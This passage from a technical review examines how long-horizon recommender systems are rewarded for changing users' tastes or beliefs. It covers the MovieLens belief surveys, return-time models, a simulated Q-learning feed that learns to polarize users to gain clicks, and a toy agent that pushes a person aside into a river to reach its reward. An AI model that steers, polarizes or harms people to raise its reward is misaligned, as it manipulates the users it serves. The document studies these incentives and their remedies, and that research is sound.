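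No published work seems to have applied the estimator to real users' logs. Lankireddy and colleagues, in their review of how recommenders influence users, cite it as a way to learn preference dynamics from data instead of taking them from an existing theory. Their other example, *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023), uses real data, including a dataset of books, but deals mainly with shifts that have outside causes. To check that its user representations capture changing preferences, it compares them with changes in the categories that people interact with, such as one reader's sharp turn away from children's books. This comparison confirms that the representations follow behaviour, but it cannot distinguish a reader who had lost interest in children's books from one who had come to expect bad ones.

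The closest test of simulated users against a live service is *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024). It trains recurrent networks on YouTube Music logs to simulate users, then connects these simulated users to the production system. Researchers can use them to try out new policies for asking people about their preferences, including policies that did not produce the logs. The paper first checks whether the simulation reproduces the statistics of live sessions, which is the sort of test the 2022 method would need before anyone relied on its forecasts of behaviour. But the simulated users have a fixed state that the recommender's policy does not affect, so the paper offers no evidence about estimating preference shifts.

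## Extra measurements: stated beliefs and return visits

Clicks alone can't show whether a user's tastes or her beliefs have changed, and any answer based on a known choice model depends on assuming that model. Some researchers use other data instead, such as what users of the film site MovieLens said they expected of a film before they watched it, or when people return to a site.

### A value the user only partly knows

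Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, divide an item's value to a user into two parts:

$$V = P + Q$$

The user knows $P$ but not $Q$ before she chooses, and the recommender has access to neither. In the politics example, the learner valued the feed's political articles at 0.8 but expected only 0.3 from them, so $P$ was 0.3 and $Q$ was 0.5.

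She picks the item with the largest product of $P$ and $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's position in the list. The first item therefore beats the tenth unless the tenth item's known value $P$ is more than 6.3 times as large. She can click a different item because it has moved up the page, even if her tastes and beliefs haven't changed.

Chaney and colleagues assume that $V$ stays approximately fixed, which rules out taste drift. Their simulated users also know 98 percent of an item's value on average, so the simulations say little about learning. But the equation helps to show what one would have to measure. If both parts can change over time, then

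$$\Delta P = \Delta V - \Delta Q$$

A user's expectation $P$ can rise because her taste changed, which raises $V$, or because she learned something, which reduces $Q$. Her choices reveal only the change in $P$. A rating that she predicts before watching a film measures $P$, and a rating that she gives afterwards measures $V$. (Real expectations can also be too high, which makes $Q$ negative. The simulations don't allow this.)

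### The MovieLens experiment

MovieLens is a noncommercial site where members rate films from half a star to five stars and get predictions of how they would rate others. It doesn't show the films themselves. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) report a six-month experiment they ran on MovieLens in 2021.

For each member, they ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split the list into consecutive groups of three. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set, so the sets had almost the same predicted ratings.

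Each day a member visited, she took a survey about ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation sets, which showed only each film's title and poster. If she hadn't seen a film, she gave the rating she expected and said how sure she was, on a five-point scale. The site then took her to its home page, which showed eight "top picks" from the recommendation set with their predicted ratings. Two of them were also in the survey.

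The next survey repeated four of the earlier questions about films. Two of the films had been top picks between surveys and two had not, so comparing how the user's answers changed for each pair shows how recommendation affected her expectations. The exposure-only set is needed because asking about a film also draws attention to it.

Aridor and colleagues invited 4,572 members, of whom 1,006 completed at least one survey and stayed enrolled for at least a week. The table shows how often they watched the films in each set, as inferred from their ratings and survey answers.

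| Set | In surveys | Eligible for top picks | Watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 1.2% |
| Exposure-only | Yes | No | 1.4% |
| Recommendation | Yes | Yes | 3.0% |

Recommending a film also raised the chance that a member opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2 percent. Exposure alone had no measurable effect on that chance.

The surveys help explain the difference. Recommending a film to a member who was unsure about it made her more certain and brought her expectation closer to the site's prediction. Both effects remained after Aridor and colleagues controlled for visits to the details page. The surveys probably understate these effects, because a member who watched the film no longer had an expectation to report. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), concludes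 that information has a stronger influence than exposure, particularly among less experienced consumers.

This is close to the test needed in the politics example, in which a feed informs a random half of its new users before their first exposure. MovieLens randomized films rather than users, and gave members a prediction rather than a guarantee. The test could fail if members ignored the information, and the surveys show whether they did.

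They don't rule out the other way, in which the recommendation makes the film itself more appealing. Films in the recommendation set appeared on the home page as well as in the surveys, so mere exposure could account for part of the gap between 1.4 and 3.0 percent. Films that the site rated lower than the member expected would help separate the two effects, because information should lower her expectation of such a film, while mere exposure should raise it.

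### Separating a wrong expectation from a changed taste

Suppose a member watches more westerns in December than in January. In both months she says what she expects of westerns she hasn't seen, and she rates the ones she watches. The table shows two explanations, with values in stars.

| Explanation | Expects in January | Rates in January | Expects in December | Rates in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
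| Her expectation was wrong | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Her taste changed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Her expectation rises by 1.5 stars in both rows, so the predicted increase in viewing is the same. Only the January ratings differ. She had underrated westerns if she liked them from the start, but her taste must have changed later if she first found them as mediocre as she had expected.

This works only if taste takes more than one film to change. In the politics example, a single extract changed the woman's taste before she had read a whole article. She would have expected 0.3 and then rated the article 0.8, just like the woman who was learning, so the expectation and rating couldn't show whether her taste or her beliefs had changed.

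Having the user rate an item she already knows well, before and after exposure to the feed, could help separate a change of taste from learning. She has little left to learn about an old favourite, so a large change in her rating is more likely to come from taste. Asking how certain she is of the articles' value to her can also help. On the change-of-taste account, she is sure that she would value them at 0.3, while on the learning account, she thinks they might be worth 0 or 0.8 to her and should say she is unsure. This evidence is weaker because people can be sure and wrong.

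### What the later MovieLens data show

From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members similar questions on its home page. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) described the procedure in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* and released the answers, along with members' ratings and the recommendations they saw. Each page covered eight films. Three were chosen at random from a monthly pool of mostly popular films, four came from the hundred films the recommender ranked highest for the member, and one was a recent release.

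The site made 3,004,020 requests and got 28,457 expectations from 3,199 members. Another 19,182 members never answered. Aridor and colleagues cut the monthly pool from about 10,000 films to about 1,100 once they could better estimate how many people would respond. They did not change the ordinary recommendations, so this dataset has no randomized control set. Only 9.5 percent of the average member's expectations were about films that also appeared in her recommendations. The dataset is therefore weakest for studying how recommendations change beliefs, which is the 2021 experiment's main strength.

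Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found 551 expectations, from 277 members, that the same member followed with a rating at least a day later. The median gap was 58 days. On average, the ratings were only 0.02 stars below the expectations, and the correlation between the two was 0.69. The best forecast from the rating records, which combined several models, had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings. Adding the member's own expectation to that forecast reduced its mean squared error by 26 percent, so people know things about their future enjoyment that the log doesn't contain.

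Expectations for these films were right on average, as economists often assume. But members chose which films to watch, and they later rated 10.2 percent of the films they expected to give five stars and 0.6 percent of those they expected to give one star. The average error was also small because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Films that members expected to give five stars got 4.5 on average, and those they expected to give half a star got 0.7.

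Chen and colleagues also report 1,444 cases in which a member rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two ratings. They use this to measure how consistently people rate films, but it also gives a rough idea of how much tastes drift. Two ratings three years apart disagree much less than an expectation and a rating two months apart. If taste drift were the main reason that ratings differ from earlier expectations, the two ratings should disagree at least as much. This suggests that most of the difference between expectations and ratings comes from wrong expectations.

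That comparison has weaknesses. The two groups contain different films and different members, and people may remember their first rating and repeat it. The comparison also can't detect a change of taste during the first viewing, because people give both ratings after it.

### What the answers have to mean

Subtracting an expected rating from an actual one makes sense only if four stars means the same thing before and after watching the film. MovieLens uses one scale for both questions, and the average difference of −0.02 is reassuring, though errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Members must also answer honestly. Aridor and colleagues assume they do, because the site is noncommercial and honest answers improve its recommendations. On a commercial feed, someone who wanted fewer political stories might exaggerate how much she expected to dislike them.

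Asking the question should not change what it measures. In the 2021 experiment, asking raised viewing slightly, from 1.2 to 1.4 percent. A member might also adjust her rating to match what she had predicted. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members had rated at least 30 days before saying that they hadn't seen them. The expectations could not have influenced these earlier ratings, but the two still had a correlation of 0.67. However, most of these members had presumably seen the film and forgotten it, and some remaining memory of it might have influenced their answers.

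Finally, ratings have to reflect taste. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings moved towards the predicted rating the site displayed. A recommended film could therefore get a higher rating without changing anyone's taste.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, raise a different problem. In their model, each item has an enrichment value $u$, which is what the user genuinely wants from it, and a temptation value $v$, which is its immediate appeal. She chooses the item with the highest score

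$$\lambda^C u + (1-\lambda^C)v$$

and rates it according to the same formula with a different weight, $\lambda^F$. The model assumes that $\lambda^F$ is larger than $\lambda^C$, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose a documentary has $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.2$, and a reality show has $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.9$. With $\lambda^C = 0.4$, the documentary scores 0.48 and the show 0.66, so she watches the show. With $\lambda^F = 0.8$, she would rate the documentary at 0.76 and the show at 0.42. Someone who saw only her choices and ratings might conclude that she had underestimated the documentary. But if she says she expects to rate the documentary highly and still doesn't watch it, the explanation is temptation, not a wrong belief.

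The rating still partly reflects temptation unless $\lambda^F$ is 1. If the documentary's $v$ rose from 0.2 to 0.7, her rating would rise from 0.76 to 0.86 even though its enrichment value stayed the same. That counts as a change of taste only if a fully informed user would value an item partly for its immediate appeal.

### When people come back

A site can record when people return without asking them anything. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier, Lazaric and Nickel (2024) infer an item's utility from when users return rather than from how long they stay. The title refers to psychology's distinction between quick, impulsive thinking (System 1) and slower, deliberate thinking (System 2). Anwar and colleagues describe the return probability in that work as a proxy for long-term satisfaction.

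One can model return times with a point process, which describes events that happen at irregular intervals. Its intensity $\lambda(t)$ is the expected number of visits per day at time $t$, given everything that has happened so far. The following equation is a simplified illustration, not the one in *System-2 Recommenders*. It gives the item shown at each past visit $i$ a quick effect and a lasting one:

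$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \Big[\, g_i\, a\, e^{-a(t-t_i)} + u_i\, b\, e^{-b(t-t_i)} \Big], \qquad a > b$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. The item directly causes $g_i$ extra visits through an effect that fades quickly, at rate $a$, and $u_i$ more through an effect that fades slowly, at rate $b$. The sum $g_i + u_i$ must average less than 1, or visits would multiply without limit.

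Suppose $a$ is 4 per day and $b$ is 0.1 per day. Then the quick effect halves in about four hours and the lasting one in about a week.

| | Sensational story | Useful story |
|---|---|---|
| Quick effect, $g$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lasting effect, $u$ | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Extra visits per day, one hour later | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Extra visits per day, one week later | 0.0025 | 0.0149 |

The sensational story looks nearly five times as good as the useful one at bringing the user back if we measure after an hour, but the useful one looks six times as good if we measure after a week.

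In this example, unlimited data would identify $g$ and $u$ only if the two effects fade at different speeds, as the taste and belief parts must in the linear models. Otherwise, the data would determine only their total. With different speeds, no other pair of exponential curves adds up to the same total at every time, so the split is unique once the slower effect is labeled "lasting". If the curves could have any shape, many different pairs would add up to the same total.

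The baseline $\mu$ must also stay constant, or a change in the user's free time could look like a lasting effect. The record must run for several weeks, long enough for the slow effect to fade. As with YouTube's log, the recommender must not choose items for unrecorded reasons that independently affect when the user returns.

### Utility, habit and expectation in return times

These conditions identify a quick effect and a lasting effect. Calling the lasting effect "utility" is a further assumption, and even if it is right, separating quick from lasting effects is different from separating taste from belief. In the politics example, the woman whose taste changed and the woman who learned that the feed was good both have a lasting reason to return, so their return times could be identical.

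People also decide whether to return before they know what the feed will show them, so the decision depends on what they expect. One excellent article may bring a new reader back for weeks because she now expects the feed to be good. A regular reader may enjoy the same article just as much but return no more often, because she already expected articles that good. The article then has a larger measured effect on the new reader's return visits, although both readers got the same value from it.

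Habit can produce a lasting effect as well. Someone who has started checking a site every morning may go on doing so after it has stopped being useful to her. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose rate of visits has momentum and whose interest runs down as she uses the site:

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_{i-1}(1-\alpha+\beta_i z_i), \qquad z_i = z_{i-1}\big(1+\gamma(1-z_{i-1})-\delta\lambda_{i-1}\big)$$

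The rate $\lambda_i$ is 1 divided by the time between visits, $\beta_i$ reflects the utility of the item she saw, and $z_i$ is her interest, between 0 and 1. Suppose every item is equally good, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$. If a user starts with full interest and one visit a day, the gap between her visits shrinks from 24 hours to about 20 by the third update, then grows to about 39 by the tenth. An analyst who inferred utility from return times alone would conclude that the items got better and then much worse.

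Saig and Rosenfeld also point out that standard self-exciting point processes can represent only positive feedback. In the two-speed example, an item can add visits but can't reduce them. If a disappointing article makes a user stay away, the model needs another term to capture this.

### What each measurement costs and covers

A site can record return times for every user without asking them to do anything. But one return time reflects everything a user saw during a visit, so estimating the effect of a single item requires many visits with different mixtures of items. Lasting effects also take days or weeks to appear. If a user never returns, the data show how long she has been away but not whether she was disappointed, lost interest or found another site.

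Stated expectations are about a particular film and are available immediately, but few people give them. MovieLens needed about 5,450 prompts for each of the 551 pairs of expectations and later ratings. Answering was voluntary, so even a large set of answers may not represent people who ignore these questions.

Aridor and colleagues hope to fill the gaps by predicting expectations from similar people's answers about similar films, much as recommenders predict ratings. Chen and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Their model used rating forecasts, film details and members' histories but explained only 31 percent of the variation in expectations. A member's earlier answers about other films were also no substitute for her answer about the film in question. A recommender could still use predicted expectations to decide which questions to ask, but treating them as measurements of belief would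 be risky.

Language interfaces may make it easier for people to say what they want. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets users type requests, such as for respectful posts with a different perspective from their own. The system scores how well each item fits the request, then combines this score with the usual engagement prediction. Using a large language model to score every item would be too slow, so a smaller model learns to imitate its judgments. Each new request then takes only one language-model computation.

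In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the system improved people's sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations. Those outcomes don't separate taste from belief. The 220,000 training examples don't either, because language models wrote the requests and judged how well films matched them.

Requests could still provide useful evidence. If a user asks for good political writing but rarely clicks on the feed's political articles, she may like reading about politics but have a low opinion of this feed. Or she may want to be someone who reads about politics, but find other stories more tempting when she chooses. Asking what she expects from the feed's political articles, and having her rate a few after reading them, would help distinguish these explanations.

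## How planning over a changeable user rewards steering

Stated expectations and return visits can help an analyst decide whether a user's tastes or her beliefs have changed. A recommender that maximizes clicks doesn't need this distinction, because any change in the user that leads to more clicks later increases its reward.

### One term for learning and for changing

Let $b$ be the recommender's state estimate. The long-horizon value of showing item $a$ is

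$$Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b'_{a,o})$$

$R(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $b'_{a,o}$ is the state estimate after the user has seen $a$ and responded with $o$, and $V$ is the most reward the recommender can expect from then on. The second term therefore includes the recommendation's entire effect on later reward.

A recommendation can raise that term by revealing what kind of user this is, which helps the recommender choose better afterwards, or by turning her into someone who clicks more. $b'$ reflects both effects, and $V$ doesn't show which one produced the gain.

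In the football example, a user is equally likely to be keen or indifferent. A keen user clicks a football story with probability 0.6, and an indifferent user with probability 0.2. Seeing one football story makes an indifferent user keen with probability 0.1. Suppose there is also a travel story that everyone clicks with probability 0.42 and that doesn't change whether anyone is keen. The recommender picks a story at each of two steps and doesn't discount.

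Starting with football earns 0.4 at the first step, compared with 0.42 for travel. If the user clicks, football is also the better second choice, with a click probability of 0.51. If she doesn't, travel is better. The second step is worth 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.456, compared with 0.42 after a travel story. Over both steps, starting with football is the better plan, earning 0.856 compared with 0.84.

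Switching off each effect in turn shows where the extra 0.036 at the second step comes from.

| Recommender can use her response | Football can make her keen | Value of the second step |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.420 |
| Yes | No | 0.452 |
| No | Yes | 0.420 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.456 |

Learning about the user is worth 0.032 by itself, and changing her without learning about her is worth nothing. The remaining 0.004 appears only when both happen, so it can't be credited to either one. Even someone who knew every probability could not divide all of the future term between learning about the user and changing her.

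In the politics example, the recommender already knows how the user will respond after every history, so it has nothing to learn about her. Any gain from showing politics first comes from changing her. The table gives the expected clicks for each two-step plan, followed by the value of the same items judged by her taste. On the belief account, her taste for politics was 0.8 all along. On the taste account, the last column uses her original taste of 0.3.

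| Plan | Expected clicks | Value if her belief changed | Value by original taste if her taste changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, news | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| News, politics | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Politics, news | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Politics, politics | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A myopic recommender starts with other news, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A planner with discount factor $\gamma$ starts with politics if the better second step makes up for the worse first one. Over two steps, this requires $0.3 + 0.8\gamma > 0.5 + 0.5\gamma$, or $\gamma$ above two thirds. If the user stays indefinitely, any $\gamma$ above 0.4 is enough.

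The planner's total is 1.1 whether the user was learning or her taste changed. Judged by her own taste, the plan is the best of the four in the first case and the worst in the second.

Mladenov and colleagues write that the "main promise" of reinforcement learning is to identify the user's hidden state and influence it, for instance to "create new interests or improve awareness and satisfaction". The planner receives the reward whether the user's tastes or beliefs have changed.

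### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally define the harmful version of this. In their opening example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. A recommender that records only clicks has the same recorded state for both students, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Something outside that state must therefore affect what happens next, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call it $\theta^T$.

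In a causal influence diagram of the problem, arrows run from the recommender's decisions through other variables to its reward. Designers want the recommender to use the path that runs from the recommendation to the recorded clicks and then to the reward. A second path runs from the recommendation to $\theta^T$, then to later clicks, and then to the reward.

The second path can give the recommender what *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. A diagram admits such an incentive on a variable if a directed path leads from a decision to the reward through that variable. "Admits" means the incentive exists for some choices of the numbers behind the arrows, but not necessarily all. The two-step politics example has both paths, but with a discount of 0.5 the planner still does best by showing other news.

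Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish two definitions. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing $\theta^T$. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

The planner in the politics example meets the second definition. If exposure had no effect on the user, she would keep clicking politics with probability 0.3, and training would lead the recommender to show other news. Because exposure does affect her, the recommender shows politics instead. The planner would also meet the definition if the user had merely found out that the feed's political articles were good. Kasirzadeh and Evans say in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and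 "interests" interchangeably, so their definition counts accurate information as tampering whenever the recommender gains from providing it.

### The polarizing simulation

To show that an ordinary algorithm can find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user. At each step, the feed picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.999. Each training episode begins with one of five users, chosen at random.

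| User | Clicks on left-wing source | Clicks on centrist source | Clicks on right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans build polarization into the users. When a left-wing user sees an article from the right-wing source, her probability of clicking on the left-wing source is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the resulting probability capped at 0.75. The reverse holds for right-wing users, and the centrist doesn't react. The rule simplifies a finding from field research that exposure to opposing political views on social media made some people more partisan.

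The recommender learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each state and updates it from experience. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the plain form over the neural-network version that companies use because the plain form provably converges to the best policy. So if the recommender polarizes users, that can't be because it failed to find the best policy.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spends most of the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, and the users' responses reveal their type. In the second quarter it mostly shows right-wing articles, which these users rarely click. In the second half it mostly shows left-wing articles, which the users have become more likely to click. It does the reverse with right-wing users, and it shows the centrist user mainly what that user liked from the start. The same three phases appear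 with users who were not in the training set, such as an extreme left-wing user who clicks left-wing articles with probability 0.5 and centrist and right-wing articles with probability 0.05 each.

A worked example shows how steering can earn more clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies a strong-left user's click probability by 1.1. (The paper's description requires only that the multiplier average more than 1.) The first such article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because she clicks it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. It also adds 0.04 to her probability of clicking each later left-wing article, so eight of those make up the loss. Over 30 steps, seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones earn about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing articles throughout. Over five steps, the best plan would be to show her only left-wing articles.

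The result therefore depends on the polarization rule, the ceiling and the episode length, all of which Kasirzadeh and Evans chose. They say they wanted to test whether an algorithm would use an opportunity to polarize people, not to model polarization in detail. The simulation succeeds as that test, but it does not estimate how often such opportunities arise on a real feed or how large they are.

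Their comparison with a safer policy is less clear. The baseline recommends at random for ten steps and then keeps to whichever source has had the most clicks per recommendation. It performs about as well as the trained recommender, and Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that the algorithm tends to tamper even when other policies do nearly as well. But about a third of the ten random articles come from the source opposed to the user, so the baseline also polarizes people by accident and then benefits. It would be cleaner to train the same algorithm on users who don't react and see what it recommends, as their second definition suggests. Instead, they infer exploitation from the order of the recommendations. The results for the centrist user partly support this inference, because that user doesn't react and the recommender doesn't use the strategy there.

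The simulation also can't show what kind of change the recommender is causing. A left-wing user who has just read several right-wing articles may care more about her own side's politics, or she may have concluded that the right-wing source is poor and her own is comparatively good. The simulation multiplies her click probability by 1.1, which could represent either change.

### Why a click history is enough

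The recommender's state in this simulation consists of six counts, the number of recommendations from each source and the number of clicks on each. It has no model of anyone's politics, but the counts are sufficient because a left-wing user's clicks show that she is left-wing, and the number of right-wing recommendations indicates how far she has probably moved.

The politics example needs only one recorded fact, whether the user has seen the feed's political coverage. Q-learning first finds that politics earns 0.8 from users who have seen some. Its update rule then credits a first political story with its own reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

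$$Q(\text{not seen, politics}) \to 0.3 + \gamma \times 0.8$$

Nothing in this calculation represents her taste $v$ or her belief $q$. Removing an explicit model of the user's preferences from a system would therefore not remove the incentive to change them.

An explicit user model makes influence easier both to plan and to measure. A recommender with one can try thousands of sequences on simulated users and show real people only those with the highest predicted reward, whereas Q-learning first has to find the right sequence by trial and error with real people. To measure influence, an engineer can use the model to forecast how users will change, as Carroll and colleagues do to penalize unwanted shifts. She can also turn off the simulated users' reactions, retrain, and see which recommendations change, which is the test in Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition. If she has only a table of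 values for click histories, there is no separate model of user change for her to inspect.

### Myopic training, and how the incentive returns

Setting the discount to zero removes the second term from the value of a recommendation, and with it any reward for steering.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this is harder to achieve than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, for example by changing its users' interests or driving some users away. They distinguish an incentive that is *present*, because the behaviour would improve performance, from one that is *revealed* to the learner, because training would lead it to that behaviour. Myopic training hides the incentive from the learner but does not remove it.

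To test whether it stays hidden, they use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. The table gives the program's reward at each step.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A truly myopic learner should therefore defect every time. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its situation later, as the planner does when it shows politics first.

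REINFORCE with a discount of zero passes this test. It often fails when Krueger and colleagues add population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still optimizes only immediate reward, but those that happen to cooperate end up in better states and score higher, so they are more likely to be copied.

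Selection works this way even if it happens after every step. A copy that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and cooperating after cooperating earns 0, while defecting after defecting earns −1/2. The same correlation can mislead a single learner outside a population. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount of zero and occasional random moves settled into cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, because most of its data came from steps where it repeated its previous move.

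Something similar could happen at a company that trains only myopic recommenders. Suppose it runs two of them for a month and keeps whichever gets more clicks. If one happened to show new users politics early, it would earn 0.8 per political story from then on and would probably win. Although both were trained myopically, the company would be choosing between them based on a month of clicks, including those gained by changing users. Any live test long enough for users to change can therefore select for steering.

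Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever it has changed. This mostly worked in the prisoner's dilemma, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It failed in a simulated news service, where users grow more interested in whatever the service shows them and those who like its choices visit more. Even with context swapping, population-based training produced more accurate predictions and larger changes in users' interests.

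A myopic recommender can also influence users in ways that raise its immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, give clickbait as an example. Like the Choc items in the Choc-Kale model, clickbait brings more reward now and less later, so a myopic recommender always shows it. They add that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

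They identify three separate effects of lengthening the horizon. A longer horizon makes influence that takes many steps possible, gives slow influence time to make up for the reward lost early on, and accounts for later losses of reward that a short horizon misses. The first two effects favor a short horizon and the third favors a long one, so no single horizon length removes every bad incentive.

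A myopic recommender doesn't have to distinguish taste from belief, because it doesn't give up immediate reward to change either. In the politics example, it shows other news twice. This leaves the user's taste unchanged if exposure to politics would have changed it, but if exposure would have informed her, she gets items worth 1.0 to her instead of 1.6. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which the system plans for other parties, such as content creators, while a component that doesn't plan represents the user. But creators also benefit when users come to like their work, so a planner that serves creators could still gain by changing users.

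### Rewarding predicted clicks from a frozen model

Another remedy keeps the long horizon but changes the reward. The designer fits a model of the user's opinions at the start, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks that the model predicts. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes this redesign, and *Agent Incentives* shows that it removes the control incentive on the user's opinion, because changing that opinion no longer affects the reward.

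Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as the most promising idea from research on *reward* tampering, in which a program alters the rule that scores it. Most of the other ideas don't transfer. A recommender that polarizes its users changes the users but leaves its scoring rule intact, since a click still counts as 1. The other proposals also assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect what the program later observes. That assumption fails for a recommender, because it observes clicks, which depend partly on users' opinions.

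They object to the frozen model because people change for their own reasons. If someone becomes interested in politics because of an election, a recommender that relies on her old preferences will keep showing her very little about politics. Updating the model from her behaviour would fix this, but it would also incorporate changes that the recommender had caused. Updating it safely would require knowing how her interests would have developed without the recommender.

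The remedy also depends on what the designer froze. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if engineers built the user model by predicting clicks from past data, a change in how people react to recommendations would also change its predictions. Suppose such a network has fixed weights but takes the user's history as input, and has learned from the log that people who have seen the feed's political coverage click on politics with probability 0.8. A long-horizon recommender rewarded for the network's predicted clicks still gains by showing politics first. To remove the incentive, the designer has to freeze both the network and the user history it takes as input.

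*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* also warns about proxies. If another variable is correlated with the user's opinion and still affects the reward, the recommender may make the same choices to control that variable. For example, suppose a feed uses a frozen model of political interest but also earns reward for time spent on the site. It might still cultivate political interest, because politically interested people stay longer.

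Even with a properly frozen model, the designer has to decide which quantity to freeze. A model fitted to this user's early clicks gives politics 0.3, her expected enjoyment $q \times v$. It predicts 0.6 from two political stories and 1.0 from two other stories, so the recommender never shows her politics. On the belief account, freezing the 0.3 freezes her mistake about the feed together with her taste. It would be better to freeze $v$ at 0.8 and let $q$ change, but the designer would need to know both numbers.

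### Leaving one path out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the frozen model. They divide the world into a robust part, which the program may use freely, and a *delicate* part. A delicate variable, such as a person's political views, is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. The program then maximizes only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

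If $Z$ is the delicate part and $\bar a$ is a default action, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

This is the total reward if the program takes action $a$ while $Z$ changes as it would have after $\bar a$. Designers can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a default policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how $Z$ changes naturally, or by holding $Z$ at its current value, as the frozen preference model does.

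Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the program can push her into a river. Ordinary training teaches it to push. Under the path-specific objective, the program calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so the short route earns nothing and it takes the long one. If she falls in by accident, the program takes the short route. A recommender trained like this could therefore serve an interest that arose from an election without having an incentive to create one, which answers part of Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection. It would also serve an interest that it had created by accident.

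For the politics user, which pair of stories scores higher depends on whether the designer treats the change in her as one of taste, which is delicate, or of belief, which is robust. Suppose the default is to show other news. If the change counts as taste, the second political story scores 0.3, and two political stories earn 0.6. If it counts as belief, the second story scores 0.8, and the total is 1.1. Two stories of other news earn 1.0 in both cases.

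| What really changed | Designer's label | Score for politics twice | Recommender shows | Result for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Belief | 1.1 | Politics | Items worth 1.6 to her |
| Belief | Taste | 0.6 | Other news | Items worth 1.0, and she never learns about the feed |
| Taste | Taste | 0.6 | Other news | Items worth 1.0, and her taste stays as it was |
| Taste | Belief | 1.1 | Politics | Items worth 0.6 by her original taste |

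The scores depend only on the label, and nothing in the click log would reveal a wrong one. The method does what its designer wants in both cases if the label is right, but otherwise it either withholds information that would have helped her or rewards the recommender in full for changing her taste.

Classing all beliefs as robust would also be unsafe, because people can come to believe false things. A feed that leads with its best political articles can make a user expect too much of the rest, and an objective that lets the recommender use her beliefs would reward this as readily as informing her. Farquhar and colleagues count beliefs among the things it may be unethical to influence systematically. To allow honest information, a designer has to separate accurate beliefs from inaccurate ones, as well as beliefs from tastes.

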